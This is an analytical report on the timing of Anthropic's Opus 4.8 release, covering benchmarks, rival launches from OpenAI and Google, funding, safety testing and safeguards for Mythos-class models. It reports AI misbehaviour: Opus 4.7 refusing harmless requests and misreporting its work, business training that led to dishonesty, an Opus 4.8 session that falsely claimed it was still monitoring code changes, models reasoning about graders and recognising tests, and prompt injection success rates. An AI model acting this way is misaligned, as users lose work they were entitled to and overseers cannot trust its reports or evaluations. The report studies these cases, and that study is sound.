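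Opus 4.6 had reached its scores with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the two models would perform with equal thinking. Customers who depended on the old results still had a problem, because they could not recover them by giving Opus 4.7 the same budget.

Cherny dismissed MRCR, saying it stacks up distractions to trick the model and doesn't reflect how people use long documents. He said Anthropic was replacing it with GraphWalks, in which the model must trace connections through a large network described in the text, and had kept MRCR in the system card only "for scientific honesty". Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the Mythos Preview system card, published nine days before Opus 4.7 came out, so it may not have dropped the test because of Opus 4.7's bad score, though it could have known that score by then.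 The Opus 4.8 system card lists only GraphWalks under long context.

The drop matters most for tasks that require finding one passage among many similar ones, such as a clause that recurs in slightly different forms across a set of contracts. It seems to have mattered less for programming. One user reported that the model stayed coherent when working with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of code, and considered this much better than Opus 4.6.

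### Measured gains and favourable testers

Most scores improved, but retrieval fell the most. Higher is better in every row of the table. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, produced the index and GDPval-AA scores. The company behind the Cursor coding tool ran CursorBench, and the other scores come from Anthropic's tests.

| Test | What it measures | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
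| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering tasks | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| CursorBench | Programming in Cursor | 58% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks in many occupations | 1,619 | 1,753 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score over several tests | 53 | 57 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| MRCR, one million tokens | Retrieval from a long conversation | 78.3% | 32.2% |

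Vision also improved. Opus 4.7 could take in images with more than three times as many pixels as before, and in screen-reading tests at XBOW, a company that uses AI to test clients' security, the score rose from 54.5% to 98.5%. Anthropic also had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the code that had caused the March bug. When given enough of the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the fault.

Anthropic's announcement quoted 28 early testers, all of them favourable. Notion reported a third as many tool errors as with Opus 4.6, Databricks reported 21% fewer errors when working with documents, and Vercel saw "no regressions". These companies measured the model on their own work, which makes their figures more informative than general praise. But Anthropic chose whom to quote, and a tester with a bad result was unlikely to appear in a launch announcement.

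Arena avoids that bias because its visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They ranked Opus 4.7 with thinking first overall and the equivalent version of Opus 4.6 second. Opus 4.7 did not win every category, and Arena's voters don't face usage limits or bills. Still, they preferred it overall, so the hostility online probably had more to do with costs, settings and early faults than with the quality of its answers.

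Axios' launch coverage, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), called the model a meaningful upgrade but stressed that Anthropic was holding back a better one.

### Whether customers left

Business Insider counted 2,300 upvotes on a Reddit post calling Opus 4.7 a serious regression, and 14,000 likes on a post on X claiming it was no improvement over Opus 4.6. DigitalToday repeated both figures. Favilli put the Reddit post at 3,100 upvotes within 48 hours and called it the most popular complaint in that forum's history.

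If so, the post shows that the forum was unusually angry. Mowshowitz, who gathers such reactions for many releases, also found that far more people than usual disliked the new model. But upvoting takes little effort, and the people who did it may not have used the model. The satisfied majority, if there was one, had little reason to post. The totals also reflect several grievances, since DigitalToday reported that the retirement of Opus 4.5 had added to the complaints. They date from the days when the early bugs were at their worst.

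Cancellations or a fall in usage would be better evidence, but coverage of the backlash gives no figures for either, only individual cases such as a subscriber on a $200 plan who downgraded. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, but that was before Opus 4.7 came out. Later revenue would be hard to interpret, because dissatisfied customers could go back to Opus 4.6 and keep paying Anthropic, and those who stayed with Opus 4.7 could be paying up to 35% more to process the same text.

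## What OpenAI and Google released between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Users dissatisfied with Opus 4.7 soon had newer alternatives. In the six weeks before Opus 4.8, OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-5.5 and several updates to Codex, its coding agent. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model that cost about a third as much as Opus.

| Date (2026) | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI | Codex update: control of Mac apps, a built-in browser, memory and scheduled work |
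| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 for paying ChatGPT and Codex users, and through the API a day later |
| 30 April | OpenAI | A Codex command, /goal, for long tasks that run over several sessions |
| 14 May | OpenAI | Codex in the ChatGPT phone app, on every plan including the free one |
| 19 May | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

### Coding agents and Anthropic's revenue

A coding agent lets a language model carry out programming work instead of just suggesting code. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. Codex does this with OpenAI's models and Claude Code with Anthropic's.

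Most of the updates in the table improved Codex without a new model. The update described in OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) came out on the same day as Opus 4.7 and added more than 90 plugins that connect Codex to other software. In a newsletter, Kosuke (2026) advised against switching to Codex for a later update in May, because the model had not changed.

An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and every call uses tokens. This benefits Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* attributes the company's steady stream of business customers to its early focus on coding.

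Willison quoted Anthropic's February 2026 announcement that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* put the whole company's at $14 billion, so Claude Code supplied about 18% of it. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese article on the competition between Codex and Claude Code, put Claude Code at over $10 billion by the end of April and over $14 billion in June. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's total as $47 billion in May. If these figures are right, Claude Code's share had risen to between 21% and 30%. Coding as a whole probably accounted for more, because companies that make other coding tools, such as Cursor, also pay to use Claude models.

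*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could cut their spending at any time. Some customers already used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. Notion praised Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's launch announcement on 16 April, and five days later OpenAI named Notion as a company using Codex to build new features.

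### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compared the new model directly with Opus 4.7, which was then a week old.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Multi-step work through typed commands | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing real software problems reported on GitHub | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| GDPval | Professional tasks in 44 occupations (wins or ties) | 84.9% | 80.3% |
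| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 73.1% |

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model working at a command line can plan a series of steps, coordinate several tools and correct its own mistakes. Codex and Claude Code do much the same work for their users, so GPT-5.5's 13-point lead was awkward for Anthropic. But Opus 4.7 led by almost six points on SWE-Bench Pro, which is also close to what programmers pay for. OpenAI's figures therefore show only that GPT-5.5 was better at some kinds of programming. The Decoder also noted that GPT-5.5 did not come first on every test.

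These scores are now out of date. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026) was comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 59.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This is a later version of the test, so their lower scores do not mean that the newer models were worse.

The CyberGym result is more relevant to the promised access to Mythos-class models. GPT-5.5 came within 1.3 points of Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% and matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated corporate network. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, so similar scores do not prove equal skill at finding new ones.

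OpenAI nevertheless sold GPT-5.5 to any paying customer, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI used classifiers to block risky requests, warned that some users might find them annoying at first, and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for its own Mythos-class models. Once OpenAI was selling a model of comparable skill under such safeguards, holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders less of a head start and put Anthropic at greater risk of losing customers.

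GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens, the same as Opus 4.7, and $30 per million output tokens, 20% more than Opus 4.7. Both prices were double those of GPT-5.4. OpenAI argued that the new model needed fewer tokens for the same work and delivered top results on one coding index at half the cost of competing models. Prices per token are a poor basis for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic because their tokenizers split text differently.

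### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. The model cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, about three times the price of the previous Flash model, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. It was still 70% cheaper than Opus 4.7 for input and 64% cheaper for output. Google's *Gemini 3.5* claimed that the model produced text four times as fast as other leading models.

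Google reported that its cheap model scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Handy AI listed this next to 69.4% for Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5, but the Opus and GPT scores are identical to those OpenAI had published for version 2.0 of the test. The list is therefore not reliable evidence that Google's cheap model outperforms Anthropic's best.

GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks, is a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1,656 on it, against 1,753 for Opus 4.7. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 97-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of direct comparisons. Customers could therefore get somewhat worse work from Gemini 3.5 Flash at about a third of the price per token, which is a reasonable trade for routine jobs but less attractive for difficult programming.

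Google also said that it was using a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, internally and hoped to release it "next month". Nine days later Anthropic promised access to Mythos-class models, so customers comparing suppliers at the end of May could expect better models from both companies within weeks.

### Evidence of commercial pressure

Codex had 1.6 million users in early March (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). By 8 April it had 3 million a week, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, celebrated by resetting everyone's usage limits (Business Today, *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users*, 2026). Many Claude subscribers were hitting their own limits at the time. OpenAI reported more than 4 million Codex users on 21 April (*Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide*, 2026) and more than 5 million on 2 June (*Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*,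 2026).

Codex grew from 3 to 4 million weekly users in about two weeks, before GPT-5.5 came out. The next million took up to six weeks. OpenAI published only round thresholds, so actual growth may have been steadier, but the figures don't show that the new model sped it up. OpenAI also published them partly for publicity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) read the June announcement as an attempt to win attention back from Claude while both companies prepared to go public.

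Anthropic has said that weekly Claude Code users doubled in the first six weeks of 2026. But it does not publish the total (Amplifying, 2026), so nobody outside the company could tell which agent had more users in May.

Some of the press compared download counts instead. Highload's *Codex обігнав Claude Code за кількістю завантажень* (2026), a Ukrainian report, put Codex at 86.1 million downloads in the week to 3 May, up 1,397% from the previous week, and Claude Code at 7.2 million, down 38%. These figures imply that Claude Code had led by about two to one the week before. Highload attributed the reversal to developers rapidly switching to Codex, drawn by the new /goal command and tired of Claude's limits.

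The download counts do not support that interpretation. They cover downloads from npm, a service that distributes software packages, and Highload warned that they do not measure unique users. Codex had a little over 4 million weekly users, so the count would imply about 20 downloads per person. Automated systems that repeatedly reinstall the program are a likelier cause. By early June, Amplifying counted 22.6 million weekly npm downloads for Claude Code, three times Highload's figure from five weeks before. The npm counts also exclude people who install the program in other ways.

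Webnews' *Codex supera Claude Code* relayed another account of Codex overtaking Claude Code, from the technology site How-To Geek. How-To Geek attributed the change to Codex's more reliable performance, looser usage limits and faster release of new features. These reasons match the complaints about Claude that spring, but the evidence came from the writer's own switch to Codex and other developers' comments.

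However, a ZDNET survey of 138 developers later in the year found that three in four used Claude Code and just over a third used Codex, according to News Anyway's *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026). The respondents had answered requests from a journalist, so they may not be typical. News Anyway also published the results in September, after both companies had released newer models. Still, 22% of respondents used both agents, which suggests that many developers who took up Codex in the spring kept using Claude Code.

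Anthropic also appeared to have a large lead in business spending on coding. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Claude's share of companies' AI coding work at 42% to 54% and OpenAI's at about 21%. These shares are too old to show what happened in May. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) had already published the 42% in December, and PitchBook (2026) paired the 54% with Claude Code's revenue from February.

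OpenAI was competing for that business. In April it signed up consulting firms including Accenture, Capgemini and PwC to help bring Codex to large companies, and in May it partnered with Dell to offer Codex in companies' own data centres. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is partnering with Accenture, Capgemini, and PwC* (2026) described this as part of a return to coding and business customers after OpenAI had cut back other projects. OpenAI was also under pressure, because it was trying to catch up in the market where Anthropic was strongest.

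This did not visibly hurt Anthropic's revenue in the spring. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second, which covers the whole period between the two Opus releases. Growth slowed only in the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz partly attributed the slowdown to people's dislike of Opus 4.7 and its next two successors, so a poor reception may take months to affect sales.

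In April, Anthropic also seemed to behave more like a company short of computing capacity than one short of customers. Highload reported that from about 21 April, Anthropic tested a change on 2% of new users that could have removed Claude Code from the $20 Pro plan. Three weeks later, OpenAI was offering Codex on phones to free users. The pressure on Anthropic mostly threatened its reputation among developers and its future growth.

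### How often OpenAI and Google released models

OpenAI was already releasing models about as often as Anthropic did in May. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 in early March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The three intervals average between 38 and 48 days, depending on the exact date in December. Kim's *GPT-5.5 Explained* puts the last interval at just under seven weeks.

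The average includes GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialised for programming. Without it, the gaps between OpenAI's general flagship models were about three months and then seven weeks. The last three Opus intervals were 73, 70 and 42 days, so by this stricter count both companies shortened their release cycles in the spring.

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. It began the 3.5 generation with Flash on 19 May, but the Pro model was not due until June. That would make the wait for Google's next top model longer than the wait for its last one.

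Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Gemini 3 and paused work on advertising, shopping and health products so that staff could improve ChatGPT, as Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reported in December. A competitor's launch can therefore change a company's priorities within weeks, but GPT-5.2 followed so soon that OpenAI must have already been working on it.

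Anthropic and OpenAI also launched products on the same day twice in ten weeks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out on 5 February, and Opus 4.7 and the large Codex update both came out on 16 April. Both days were Thursdays, as was the day GPT-5.5 launched, and a shared preference for Thursdays makes it more plausible that the dates matched by chance. Even if one company did time its launches to match the other's, it would have needed to move a finished product by only a few days.

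By May 2026, OpenAI was thus normally releasing a new model every six weeks, and Anthropic was moving its Opus line towards its closest rival's pace. OpenAI had not replaced GPT-5.5 when Opus 4.8 came out, but Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) reported that an entry for GPT-5.6 had briefly appeared in Codex's logs.

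## The release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the explanations for its timing

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 into this competition at the same price per token as Opus 4.7 and described it as only a modest improvement. *41 Days*, from the newsletter aicentral, reported that the score on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro rose from 64.3% to 69.2%. Anthropic reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to point out flaws in its own code. New features included "dynamic workflows", which let Claude Code split a large job among hundreds of copies of the model, and a setting in the Claude app for how much effort the model puts into an answer.

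The announcement gives no reason for the date, and no Anthropic employee appears to have explained it in an interview. Axios and Quartz covered the launch without suggesting a reason. The available explanations come from journalists and newsletter writers who cite nobody at the company.

### How a guess became a cause

Most of these explanations go back to two sentences in TechCrunch's report, which OODA Loop excerpted. TechCrunch wrote that users' cool response to Opus 4.7 "may have something to do with" the speed of the release. It then noted that new releases for OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Flash had increased the pressure on Anthropic to keep pace, but did not directly say that they had affected the date of Opus 4.8.

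Other outlets were less careful. Knowledge Hub Media credited TechCrunch, but wrote that the speed was "likely in part due to" the reception and the competition. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 4.8 di Anthropic segnala le proprie incertezze* kept "could" but applied it to the rivals as well, and added that Anthropic could not just stand by. De Boer's headline stated without qualification that Anthropic was racing to fix Opus 4.7.

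These outlets added no evidence about the timing, so their agreement adds little to TechCrunch's original guess. aicentral did add some by listing faults in Opus 4.7 that the new model corrected. But it also argued that the short interval itself suggested a response to the bad reception, which is circular because the interval is what needs explaining.

### Repairing Opus 4.7

If Anthropic hurried Opus 4.8 out to repair its predecessor's reputation, the new model should fix what people had complained about. It fixed many of the faults in behaviour but did much less about the costs.

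| Complaint about Opus 4.7 | What changed with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | Substantially fewer such refusals in Anthropic's tests |
| Misreports its own work | No misreporting of flawed results in one of Anthropic's tests, a first for a Claude model |
| Wordy code comments and faulty tool use | Fixed, according to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin |
| Thinks too little in the app, with no manual override | New effort setting, though the model still decides when to think |
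| Uses more tokens for the same text | No change |
| Offers no fixed thinking budget | No change |
| Retrieves poorly from very long texts | Unknown, because Anthropic stopped reporting the test in question |

Customers saved a little on long tasks. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, running Artificial Analysis' set of tests on Opus 4.8 at maximum effort cost $4,686, 8% less than on Opus 4.7 but 40% more than on GPT-5.5. Anthropic also raised the usage limits in Claude Code again because the higher effort settings use more tokens.

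The remark from Cognition is the best evidence that Anthropic had the reception of Opus 4.7 in mind. Anthropic included it in the launch announcement when it could have chosen a quotation that did not mention problems with that model. In the same quotation, Cognition says that Opus 4.8 "improves on Opus 4.6", which suggests that it was still using the older model as its standard.

Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile AI agents, but found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran the new model in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business, and found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct. However, Opus 4.8 made less money because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic said it was still working on a way to teach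 business skills without the side effects. It may have released the model at that point because it was in a hurry, or because it was content to leave the problem to the next version.

Anthropic also had limited time to change Opus 4.8 in response to angry users. The complaints began on 16 April, and the finished model had to be tested before 28 May. That probably left a few weeks, enough to adjust the later stages of training but not to build a new model from scratch. Anthropic does not say when it found the dishonesty problem, so it may have done so before Opus 4.7 went on sale.

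Anthropic's versioning policy makes the repair explanation more plausible than it would be for some other companies, because even a small correction to Opus 4.7 had to be released as a new model. But new versions normally fix some of their predecessor's faults, whatever the reason for their timing, and Opus 4.8 would probably have done so after ten weeks too. The reception of Opus 4.7 plausibly explains some of the hurry, but nothing in the record shows that it was the main reason.

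### Pressure from OpenAI and Google

Competition is a weak explanation for the timing, because Anthropic had faced much the same pressure before without speeding up. In the 70 days between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Competition may have been fiercer in May, when Codex was growing quickly and GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in some security tests, but it was already strong in February, and the release pace did not change until April.

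The rival launches only partly explain the timing. GPT-5.5 came out five weeks before Opus 4.8, early enough for Anthropic to adjust its plans, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came out nine days before, too late to influence the model itself. BitsMinds, an AI news site, wrote that a leaked file named Opus 4.8 on 25 May, only six days after Google's launch. That launch could have moved Anthropic's release date by a few days at most.

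Opus 4.8 also still trailed GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work where OpenAI's lead was most awkward for Anthropic. One of its clearest programming gains came on SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.7 had already been ahead. Opus 4.8 took first place on Artificial Analysis' combined index and kept it for about a week, until Fable 5 came out. The ranking was good publicity, but Anthropic already had a stronger model awaiting release.

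Anthropic's response to competitors is easier to see in the new features and prices than in the release date. Axios noted that customers increasingly wanted to use AI more cheaply, and that the launch emphasised tools for controlling spending. Anthropic cut the price of fast mode, in which the model works 2.5 times as fast, from $30 to $10 per million input tokens and from $150 to $50 per million output tokens. Willison found that only organisations in a research preview could use fast mode, so the benefit was narrower than the announcement implied. Anthropic did not change its standard price, but said it was developing models that would offer many of Opus's capabilities for less.

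### The funding round and the planned share sale

On the day it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion. The round valued the company at $965 billion, including the new money. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon.

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation had been $380 billion in February, so it had grown to about two and a half times that in a little over three months. The new valuation was 13% above the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Fortune (2026) compared the new figure to the annual output of Switzerland.

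Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company files this document for the regulator to review before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price, and it said the sale would depend on market conditions.

BitsMinds connected these events to the release, arguing that a 41-day upgrade cycle looked less like routine engineering than like a company "sprinting to set the terms before it prices". A new model would help persuade investors that Anthropic was ahead, but the investors in this round had agreed their price by the time the public saw Opus 4.8. The company was valued at $900 billion before the new $65 billion was added, and BitsMinds itself mentioned earlier reports of a valuation near that figure. Anthropic could have shown investors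 the model in private, but then the public release date would hardly have mattered to them.

The planned share sale was too far off to explain the hurry. The regulator's review had only begun, and Fable 5 displaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best public model within two weeks. Investors pricing the shares later would care far more about the newest models and the company's revenue than about Opus 4.8. A habit of frequent launches could still impress them, but that would be a reason to release models often all year rather than to hurry this one.

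Anthropic's previous funding round is also evidence against the financing explanation. It closed in February, and Opus 4.6 came out that month, an ordinary 73 days after its predecessor. In May, the funding and Opus 4.8 announcements did not mention each other. In the funding announcement, Anthropic attributed its growth to businesses adopting Claude, and named Claude Code and Cowork, a general-purpose agent, but no particular model.

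Anthropic may have arranged the coincidence for publicity, since a company can easily move the release of a finished product by a few days. That would explain why it chose 28 May over, say, 4 June, but not why Opus 4.8 took six weeks when the previous three Opus models had each taken at least ten.

Anthropic said in its funding announcement that it had recently signed agreements for large amounts of computing capacity with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. This could have made a launch easier, because more capacity would help Anthropic raise usage limits and serve a model that uses many tokens. Anthropic did not disclose how much of the capacity was already running in May, so it is hard to say whether it helped with the launch.

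### Faster work or smaller steps

AI tools may also have sped up the work. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code and run experiments, so better models could shorten the time to the next one. To do as much work for Opus 4.8 in 42 days as it did for Opus 4.7 in 70, Anthropic would have had to work about 1.7 times as fast.

Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked for such an effect and found no lasting doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It applied the same conclusion to Opus 4.8 without surveying its staff again. This conclusion does not rule out a smaller speed-up, including one of 1.7 times.

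But Opus 4.8 was a smaller step than Opus 4.7, so the short interval is not evidence of faster progress. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6.8 points in the 70 days before Opus 4.7 and by only 1.0 point in the 42 days before Opus 4.8. Scores near 90% leave little room to improve, which probably explains part of the slowdown. Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests, also rose only slightly, from 154.1 for Opus 4.7 to 155.5 for Opus 4.8. That is a third of the way from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, which scored 158.3. Anthropic based these index figures on 11 tests, compared with 25 for earlier launches, so they are less precise than usual.

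The system card also shows why AI assistance did not simply multiply the researchers' output. Anthropic sampled about 5,600 internal sessions with Opus 4.8 and published five cases in which it fell short of a competent human researcher. In one, a user asked the model to monitor a set of proposed code changes until they passed their tests. The model repeatedly reported that it was monitoring them when the monitoring had stopped, and the user kept finding the failures first. After a correction, the model wrote itself a rule about this and then broke it several times.

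Mowshowitz attributed some of the faster pace of releases to faster progress in the models' core abilities. He thought most of it came from companies choosing to ship small advances they would once have skipped, because they now gain more from doing so. Opus 4.8 fits this explanation well, since Willison found that its specifications had hardly changed from Opus 4.7. Techzine's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8, promising a more honest model* reported improvements ranging from less than one percentage point to nearly nine, and expressed doubt that users would notice much difference from day to day.

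The best-supported explanation is that Opus 4.8 was a small upgrade, but this explains only why a short interval was possible. Opus 4.1 was also a small upgrade and took 75 days, so Anthropic must also have chosen to release Opus 4.8 sooner. By May it had already tested a stronger model, which gave it a new reason to think an earlier release would be safe.

### What Anthropic tested and what it skipped

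Before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed how much the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It ran automated tests, had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and held trials to measure how much the model helped human participants. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only the automated tests. It reasoned that because Mythos Preview had stayed below the company's threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, the weaker Opus 4.8 must also be below it.

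The argument is reasonable as long as Opus 4.8 was weaker in this field. It scored lower on most of the tests, with two exceptions. One tested whether a model could get round the screening that DNA suppliers use, and Anthropic said a fault in the automatic grading had wrongly marked down Mythos Preview. The other tested predictions of how biological sequences behave. Anthropic argued that only the predictions for the best sequences matter in practice, and added a measure on which Opus 4.8 did worse. Both explanations may be right, but Anthropic added that measure after its usual one had put Opus 4.8 ahead, and the expert tests it skipped would have been a useful check.

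Mowshowitz accepted that the evidence was sufficient but disliked the decision, because he thinks companies should stay in practice at manual testing. He also warned that a company could withhold one model as too dangerous, then use that model's existence to justify fewer precautions for the next. He did not think Anthropic had done this, since it had withheld Mythos Preview over concerns about hacking, not biology.

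Mowshowitz objected more strongly to a change in the threshold. In April it had covered models that could "significantly help" people create such weapons. By May it covered only models that could replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic called this a clarification and said its earlier conclusions held under either wording. Mowshowitz considered it a weakening because a model has to be more capable to reach the new threshold.

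In cybersecurity, Anthropic ran a fuller set of tests, and Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of them. Every row of the table except the last shows results without the safeguards that block dangerous requests.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: attempts ending in a full working attack | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
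| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| CyberGym with safeguards on | 7.1% | 1.0% | – |

Opus 4.8 remained far behind Mythos Preview at writing attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. The safeguards blocked more on Opus 4.8 than on its predecessor (last row), although Opus 4.8 was the stronger model. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic did not seem to have tried to jailbreak the safeguards in these tests, so the low figures apply to an attacker who does not try to get around them.

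Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will follow them. With safeguards and thinking on, single attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time in programming tasks, up from 0.4% for Opus 4.7. The rate rose from 0.6% to 5.1% when the model was operating a computer. It fell from 4.2% to 0.5% when the model was using a browser, though the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz suspected that resistance declined because Anthropic had removed the training against hostile agents. If so, the decline was another drawback of making the model more honest.

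Anthropic disclosed more about some outside tests than others. Gray Swan, a security company, helped run a week-long contest in which experts won prizes for successful prompt injections without knowing which models they were attacking. Opus 4.8 was harder to attack than Sonnet 4.6 but easier than Opus 4.7. AISI tested an early checkpoint rather than the released model, and found no case in which it sabotaged AI safety research on its own initiative. The system card gives no dates or duration for the tests by AISI or Andon Labs, so outsiders cannot judge whether these testers had enough time.

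AISI also found that Opus 4.8 could tell real use from artificial copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. This weakens all the behavioural tests somewhat, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Similarly, Anthropic found that during training the model reasoned more than its predecessors about how a grader would mark its answers, but saw no sign that this made it behave worse. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had again asked to review its alignment findings, noted that no test was designed specifically to detect a model gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements, but released the model without them.

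None of this shows that Anthropic cut testing short to meet a date. It tested successive versions of the model throughout the later stages of training, so much of the work ran alongside development. The alignment tests took over a hundred hours of expert time (about two and a half working weeks for one person), and AI models did most of the reading. Anthropic probably saved the most time by leaving out the expert and human trials on weapons. However, it could have justified leaving them out for Opus 4.7 in the same way, since it had finished testing Mythos Preview by then, and Opus 4.7 still took 70 days.

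### A stronger Opus in time for Fable 5

Anthropic may also have wanted a better Opus ready for Fable 5, which it launched twelve days after Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. This explanation is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor any of the press coverage gives it as a reason for the release date.

Opus 4.8 suited this role better than its predecessor. Classifiers inevitably flag some harmless requests, and users whose requests went to Opus would want a good answer. Opus 4.8 was less likely to refuse them. Its safeguards also blocked more of the dangerous security work, which matters when another system has already judged many of the requests it receives suspicious. Anthropic had good reasons to make both improvements anyway, so they only weakly support the inference.

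aicentral came close to this explanation by reading the launch as preparation for Mythos-class models. It based this on the new features and did not mention the transfer of flagged requests. The effort setting and dynamic workflows would be more useful with a stronger and more expensive model, because they control how much computing each task uses and how to divide a large job. Anthropic also let developers change a model's instructions and permissions in the middle of a task. Releasing these features with Opus 4.8 gave customers almost two weeks to get used to them.

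The coming release of Fable 5 also gave Anthropic a reason not to wait the usual ten weeks. On that schedule, Opus 4.8 would have come out in late June or early July, after a much stronger model. In May, Anthropic could still present Opus 4.8 as the best model anyone could buy. It knew this would not be true for long, because on the day of the release it also promised Mythos-class models within weeks.

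This explanation fits the dates better than the funding round or the rival launches do, but it also has a weakness. Opus 4.7 could have answered the flagged requests, though less well, and Anthropic could have replaced it later without delaying Fable 5.

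## From the promise of access "in the coming weeks" to the release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June, 12 days after promising customers such models "in the coming weeks". The promise depended on stronger safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic's public statements about progress on those safeguards were hard to reconcile.

### Four statements in 18 days

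On 22 May, in its progress report on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview. Six days later, when it announced Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "swift progress". On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations to the program and said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and declared its safeguards ready.

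| Date (2026) | Occasion | State of the safeguards | Timing of general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Progress report on Glasswing | No company has strong enough ones | "In the near future" |
| 28 May | Release of Opus 4.8 | "Swift progress" | "In the coming weeks" |
| 2 June | Expansion of Glasswing | Anthropic has "yet to develop" them | No date, but "as quickly as we can" |
| 9 June | Release of Fable 5 | "Robust enough for a general release" | Immediate |

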